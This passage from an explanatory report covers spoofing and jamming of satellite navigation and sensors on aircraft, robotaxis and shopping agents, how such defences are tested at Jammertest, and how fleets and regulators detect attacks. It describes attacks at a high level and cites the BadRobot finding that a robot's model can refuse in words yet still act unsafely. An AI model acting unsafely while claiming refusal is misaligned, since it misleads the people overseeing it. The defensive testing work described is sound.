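The mildest fallback is to stop using the doubtful input, which works only if the agent has something else to use. Airliners can navigate with inertial sensors and ground radio beacons, but in the region that reported to CANSO, controllers had to guide the aircraft by radar in 513 of the 2,653 cases. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids.

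Backups can also depend on the input they are supposed to replace. EASA tells airlines to check for this before flying into an affected area, and CANSO warns that even systems designed to protect against satellite failures increasingly rely on satellites. False data may stay in an aircraft's memory after the signal has gone, so the pilots' federation recommends resetting all systems on the ground after any flight that may have encountered interference. Falling back is easier for a shopping assistant, which can ignore a product's reviews and compare prices and specifications instead.

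An agent can also keep the input and widen its safety margins. Hay told Hunt that controllers space aircraft further apart if the aircraft have met interference on the way to the Atlantic. This may keep an aircraft off the most efficient routes, so the flight takes longer and burns more fuel. A robotaxi could leave a longer gap to the car in front, and a dispatcher could treat a driver's position as an approximate area instead of an exact point.

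Slowing down is very effective for a road vehicle because braking distance grows with the square of speed:

braking distance = v²/2a

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. A car that slows from 60 to 40 km/h needs less than half the distance to stop and gains time for a second check. On a motorway, though, a car that suddenly slows endangers the traffic behind it.

A stopped car can't run into anyone, but it matters whether it stops at the kerb or in a traffic lane, and for how long. A plane can't stop in flight, and a drone can hover only until its battery runs low, after which it has to land on whatever is below.

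Asking a person is useful when the agent can wait. A shopping assistant loses little by asking before it pays. For a fleet of vehicles, if a person took two minutes over each of the 10,098 alarms in the example above, a million trips would need about 337 hours of work to find 99 attacks. The person may also be looking at the same false data as the agent, as a dispatcher does when a manipulated tracker shows a stolen load on the right road. Help can also be slow to arrive. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* reported in June 2026 on a driver who spent 50 minutes stuck behind two Waymos at a junction before calling the police.

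### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis in San Francisco to protest against plans to let Waymo and Cruise expand their services. A car with a cone on it switched on its flashing lights and stayed where it was, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a republished NPR report. KION reported that the car remained stuck until a technician came to reset it. The activists told Mission Local (2023) that company teams could arrive within about ten minutes.

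Neither company answered NPR's questions about why a cone disabled its cars. If the software took the cone for a sign that the road was closed, this was a simple kind of spoofing, with a real cone and a false meaning. If the cone just blocked a sensor's view, it was closer to jamming. In both cases the car did something reasonable for a machine that could not tell whether the way ahead was clear. On the five-factor rating, the method scores 1 point at most, for a few seconds of access to a car on a public street. (This is an estimate, like the earlier scores.)

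*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Cruise said the protest had little effect on its fleet but risked causing congestion. Waymo called it vandalism. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR he had found that ordinary objects near the road could make open-source driving software halt or swerve, partly because developers make it overly cautious. His results do not come from Waymo's or Cruise's software.

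People have kept stopping robotaxis since then, sometimes violently. In August 2025, prosecutors charged a man over four incidents involving Waymo cars, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). In one, he allegedly jumped onto a car and put a cone on its sensors. In another, he allegedly caved in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside.

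A man in Denver has stopped Waymos about 30 times since the company began service there in September 2026. He pulls up in front of them, puts cones around them and throws eggs (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Waymo spent about $2,000 on cleaning and temporarily took the cars out of service, according to a press report that Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) reproduces.

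Waymo said it works with the police and supports any enforcement they think appropriate. Denver prosecutors did not charge the man because he had caused no damage, though they are still looking for a legal way to stop him. The San Francisco charges were for vandalism, most of them for damage above $400. The law therefore seems to deter people least from the cheapest attack, which is stopping a car without damaging it.

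### Should a robotaxi stop by default?

The best argument for having a robotaxi stop is the danger of it driving on. In May 2026 a Waymo carried Elliot Slade into a construction zone on Highway 101. It "went through the cones and then sped up", he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Waymo suspended its motorway service that month because of trouble with construction zones. In November another of its cars tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, as Woodard (2026) describes in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. Teaching Waymo's cars to ignore cones that look like a prank would probably make such errors more common, and they can kill road workers.

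Stopping can be dangerous too. In May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo and shattered its windscreen while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. A human driver would probably have tried to drive away.

Stopped cars also get in the way of other people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos got stuck at junctions where the traffic lights were out and caused gridlock. By the end of the fireworks show on 4 July 2026, they had stopped in traffic lanes. Neither incident involved spoofing. But a fleet that runs the same software can stop all at once, which human drivers rarely do, and a false input that reached many cars might have the same effect.

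In 2023, San Francisco's fire chief complained of both errors, describing robotaxis that blocked fire engines and others that ran over hoses and entered active fire scenes. Her department had logged 66 incidents in a little over a year. Changing only how readily the cars stop would reduce one problem and make the other worse. The trade-off has persisted through several generations of software. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's data show far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but that a CNN investigation found its cars still disrupt emergency responses.

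Mayor Daniel Lurie has asked California to make companies prove that they can "keep people moving" before they deploy their cars. Waymo replied in a statement that it had successfully served some of the city's biggest events and would continue working with city agencies, but it did not say what it would change.

On balance, a car that can't tell whether the road ahead is clear should first stop, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only minutes, while driving on by mistake can kill someone. But it shouldn't be left stopped in the road. After the first few seconds, the car could look for a way to move slowly to the kerb, and a remote operator could check the cameras and authorise it to move. A passenger under attack should be able to reach that operator immediately. Strangers could still stop the car, as they can stop any careful human driver by stepping into the road, but they would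 have less control over how long it stayed there.

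## Testing the agent and watching it in service

A supplier who calls an agent "protected against spoofing" may mean that its receiver rejected one false signal in a laboratory, or that the whole vehicle kept driving safely while testers attacked it. A reviewer has to find out which, because the first result is weak evidence for the second.

### Sensor, model and whole system

An attack succeeds against a sensor if the sensor takes in false data, for example when a receiver reports the wrong position. It succeeds against a model if the model's output is wrong, for example when it detects a car on an empty road. It succeeds against the whole system if the agent then does something it shouldn't, such as braking hard.

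Suppose an attack puts false points into a LiDAR scan in 90% of attempts. The software reports an object in 50% of those cases, and the car brakes hard in 20% of the cases where it does. The success rate against the whole car is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

or 9%, a tenth of the figure for the sensor. Real gaps can be about as large. The stickers that hid road signs from academic models about half the time did so in under 7% of runs with commercial cars.

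Tests of single parts can also make an agent look safer than it is. BadRobot, an earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues, found that a robot's model may refuse a request in words and still act unsafely. A high detection rate can also mislead, because a detector that recognises every attack one second too late prevents no crashes.

Levin's *Jammertest* describes how Norway's public roads administration learned to test more than the receiver. In 2018 it took part in jamming a car's navigation unit and two identical standalone receivers. The car's unit showed a position 318 metres underground before it stopped working. One of the receivers, inside a building, showed a journey of more than 6,000 kilometres south, while the other stopped. Levin concludes that a car's navigation has to be treated as a complete stack of hardware and software, because something can go wrong at every level.

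A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It needs test results for each harm that matters, taken from the whole system with the fallback switched on. Sensor and model tests support these results by showing why the system withstood an attack and which tests to repeat after an update.

### Where testing is legal

Most testing starts in simulation, where a team can run thousands of trials and let cars crash. The results depend on how accurately the team simulates the sensors and attacks. Recordings of real interference are more realistic. The European Space Agency (ESA) recorded over 100 terabytes of data at a Norwegian trial in 2025 and can replay them to new equipment in its laboratory, according to ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025). But replayed signals don't change in response to the agent, such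 as when a car steers off course, so replay suits tests of receivers better than tests of whole vehicles.

On a closed track, testers can put up a doctored sign or a mirror and see how the car responds without endangering strangers. Radio signals, though, travel beyond the track. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers of the Norwegian trial, says that most countries allow ground transmitters to use satellite navigation frequencies only in very special circumstances, mainly military exercises. In Norway only the police and the armed forces may transmit interference, so companies have to test alongside them.

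Testers can use a private copy of the shop or map service as the equivalent of a closed track for testing shopping agents and map services. For map services, this avoids the risk to real drivers that limited the Waze experiments.

### What Jammertest has found

Jammertest is the world's largest open trial of satellite navigation under attack. Norwegian authorities hold it every September around the village of Bleik, on the Arctic island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the signals. It has separate areas for powerful transmitters, small jammers, convoys of cars, and aircraft landing at the local airport. Cars can drive a winding seven-kilometre road that passes in and out of the interference, so testers can see how well the cars' inertial sensors take over.

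The 2025 round had 360 participants from 120 organisations. *The invisible war*, an article from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), describes carmakers driving in a convoy around a Finnish car used in an attempt to disable their navigation. An air ambulance helicopter and the Swedish defence research agency also took part. The latest round ran from 14 to 18 September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Nkom survey reveals high dependence on satellite navigation*.

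Participants receive a transmission plan beforehand and an official log afterwards, so they can match each strange reading to the signal that caused it. This is rarely possible elsewhere. *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026) notes that most outdoor interference is illegal or military, and that its details are unknown or only partly disclosed.

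Ordinary equipment was often easy to fool in these trials. At the first, smaller trial in 2021, all three cars tested accepted false positions, and only one warned its driver that satellite positioning was lost or unreliable. In 2024, spoofing deceived smartphone location services in most test cases, according to *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025). The researchers' reference receivers could still determine their positions from satellite constellations that the organisers had not imitated. RNT Foundation's *First Results* (2022) quotes a possible explanation from an earlier round: many units that can use several constellations give GPS so much weight that false GPS signals still fool them.

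Products also respond very differently to the same attack. In 2025, FFI filmed four receivers while they were being spoofed. One showed a position moving out to sea, two showed false positions on land, and the fourth's position didn't change. A visitor's iPhone correctly showed that he was standing still, while his fitness watch recorded a fast run across the water. An FFI researcher thought the phone might have used signals that weren't being spoofed, or its motion sensors.

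A short test can miss a failure. The Norwegian Communications Authority's *Jammertest in Norway in 2022 and plans for 2023* (2023) reports that in 2022 some protections that had seemed successful failed later in the attack, and the receivers then treated the return of the genuine signals as a new attack. Testers should therefore continue the test after the first good result and record how the agent recovers.

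Simple receivers were still "constantly fooled" in 2026, according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026). In the same round of tests, five Galileo satellites broadcast an encrypted ranging signal for two hours, and receivers used it to calculate their position during spoofing. This new defence, the Signal Authentication Service, will complement OSNMA by protecting the signal that receivers use to measure distance (ESA, *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*, 2026). The result is promising, but the service still has to pass validation in 2027 before it becomes operational, and ESA has published no failure rate from the test.

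The organisers would like "survived Jammertest" to become a selling point, but they don't collect participants' results, so they can't confirm it. Participants decide what to publish. Siddiqui and Pietilä (2025), in *The Future of Secure Positioning and Timing*, report that receivers from their employer, u-blox, never followed a false position, while those of unnamed competitors did. This may well be true, but a company with bad results would have had little reason to present them in a webinar. According to their slides, customers would get the improvements only in a software release planned for early 2026, so the receiver tested was better than the one on sale.

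### How many trials are enough

If an attack works with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures of the defence in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 30 trials, p is about 10%. In other words, a defence that fails once in every ten attacks still has a reasonable chance (about 4%) of getting through 30 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit considerably:

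| Independent trials | Highest likely failure rate, no failures seen | With one failure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

The limit assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a team drives past the same doctored sign 30 times a day for ten days. If the result depends entirely on the day's light and weather, all 30 runs on a given day will agree, so the 300 runs count as only ten independent ones and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by varying the place, weather, speed and vehicle.

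The mix of attacks matters too. If a team tries ten kinds of attack 30 times each and sees no failures, its 1% limit applies only to an attacker who picks among them at random. Real attackers pick whatever works best, and for any single kind of attack the team has only 30 trials and a limit of 10%. It makes sense to spend most of the trials on serious attacks with a high feasibility rating.

A similar calculation applies to false alarms. If a detector raises none in T hours of ordinary driving, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/T per hour. A supplier who promises less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours therefore needs about 3,000 hours of driving without one to support that claim.

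None of this covers an attack that nobody tried. Three hundred clean runs against known laser attacks provide no statistical evidence about a new one, and researchers have already weakened pulse fingerprinting with methods its designers had not tested. The best available substitute is to have outsiders who know how the defence works try to beat it, and to repeat this as new attacks appear. If they fail, how much that shows depends on their skill and the time they had.

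Developers can also overestimate a defence by testing it on the data they used to build it. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) avoids this by developing its detector with data from Stanford, California, and testing it on signals recorded at Jammertest 2024. The spoofed signals in that test were rebroadcast genuine ones, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against signals generated from scratch.

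### Comparing reports across a fleet

Some attacks will appear only after an agent enters service. One vehicle with a strange reading might have a faulty sensor, but several with the same problem in the same place probably share an outside cause.

Suppose a car has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time it passes a junction. If the alarms are independent, the chance that at least five of ten passing cars raise one is about one in 40 million. But they may not be independent, because a tall building can disturb every car's satellite signals. An operator should therefore compare the junction's alarms with its record from previous weeks. The same method can detect when hundreds of shopping assistants start recommending a brand that none had mentioned the week before.

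Aviation has the best working example. Nearly every commercial aircraft broadcasts its position about twice a second through a system called ADS-B, and anyone can receive the messages. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues) describes how a Stanford University website, rfi.stanford.edu, uses them to find spoofing around the world. The site mainly looks for jumps in position that no airliner could make. Other possible signs include several aircraft reporting the same position at once, an implausibly low speed at cruising altitude, or a sudden change in the gap between the altitude from air pressure and the altitude from GPS. The last check is useful because a false satellite signal doesn't change the air pressure. The researchers know of no public spoofing map that uses it yet.

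Like ships' AIS reports, the broadcasts take their position from the vehicle's own GPS receiver, so a spoofed aircraft broadcasts a false position. The spoofer chooses that position, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the real aircraft. To map the affected area, the researchers first have to work out where the aircraft actually was.

The simplest way is to draw a line between the last good position, x₀ at time t₀, and the first good one afterwards, x₁ at time t₁. At a time t in between, the estimate is

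x(t) = x₀ + (x₁ − x₀)(t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

The estimate assumes a straight course at a steady speed, so it is inaccurate if the aircraft turns. Near Kaliningrad, jamming often blocks the position before and after the spoofing, which makes the gap longer and the estimate worse.

A better method, multilateration, ignores the position in the message and uses the radio signal that carries it. If two ground stations receive the same broadcast at times t_A and t_B, the difference in their distances from the aircraft is

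d_A − d_B = c(t_A − t_B)

where c is the speed of light. Differences between several stations give the true position, because the signal really did come from the aircraft even though its content was false. Lo and colleagues used tracks of this kind to follow a small jet that changed direction slightly while its own reports were wrong or missing.

These estimates showed how far the interference extended. Jamming around Kaliningrad reached about 250 kilometres in all directions, whereas some of the spoofing affected aircraft on only one side. These patterns help narrow down where a transmitter is and which way it points, but they don't give its exact location.

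A map may show no spoofing in an area simply because it lacks data from there. Spoofing near the border between India and Pakistan seemed to pause in late April and early May 2025, when the two countries were fighting. Lo and colleagues think it more likely that airliners were avoiding the area and so sent no reports. The tool also depends on ground stations, which are scarce in Russia, and it can detect only spoofing of the old GPS signal, L1 C/A. A robotaxi company would have similar gaps in its data for streets where its cars seldom drive.

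Phones could fill some of the gaps on the ground. *Field Detection of GNSS Interference Using Smartphones at Jammertest 2025* (2026) describes an app, CrowdShield, that detected interference with ordinary phones at a fixed site, in a convoy and on an aircraft. The published summary gives no false-alarm rate, which would matter a lot if millions of phones ran the app.

### What regulators learn

An order from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, calls the order the regulator's main structured way to get timely, mandatory data on such incidents. The current version took effect in June 2025, and in 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years.

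Most suspected spoofing would not show up in these reports, because only a crash triggers one. No report is required when a car brakes for a phantom object and drives on, or follows a false position into the wrong street. If spoofing did cause a crash, the report would show it only if the company suspected spoofing, wrote it down and left that part public. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* criticises the order for letting companies redact potentially critical details. NHTSA found that companies had even confused automated driving with driver assistance in earlier reports, and is working with them to correct the data.

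UN Regulation 155 comes closer to what is needed because it requires carmakers to monitor for cyber-attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. But the public does not normally see these reports, and a carmaker that treats a doctored sign as vandalism might leave it out of its report.

NHTSA also plans to develop tests of automated driving that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the regulatory agenda published by the White House budget office. Repeatable tests make cars easier to compare, but companies can tune their software to a test that never changes. Adding some unannounced variations to the tests would make this harder.

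Regulators could learn much more if operators also had to report unexplained conflicts between sensors, even when there was no crash. Most of these would have innocent causes, so a monthly count by type and place would be more practical than a full report on each.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

1. Did the testers attack the whole agent, and did they measure what it did or only what it detected?
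2. Do customers have the same hardware and software as the agent in the test?
3. Who chose the attacks, and did anyone who knew the defence try to beat it?
4. How many independent trials did each kind of attack get, and what failure rate do they still allow?
5. How many false alarms per hour did the agent raise in ordinary use, including in bad weather and unfamiliar places?
6. What did the agent do after an alarm, and how long did it take to recover once the attack ended?
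7. Does the operator compare alarms across its fleet, and where does it have too few vehicles to notice a problem?
8. Will the supplier show the failed runs and the original logs?
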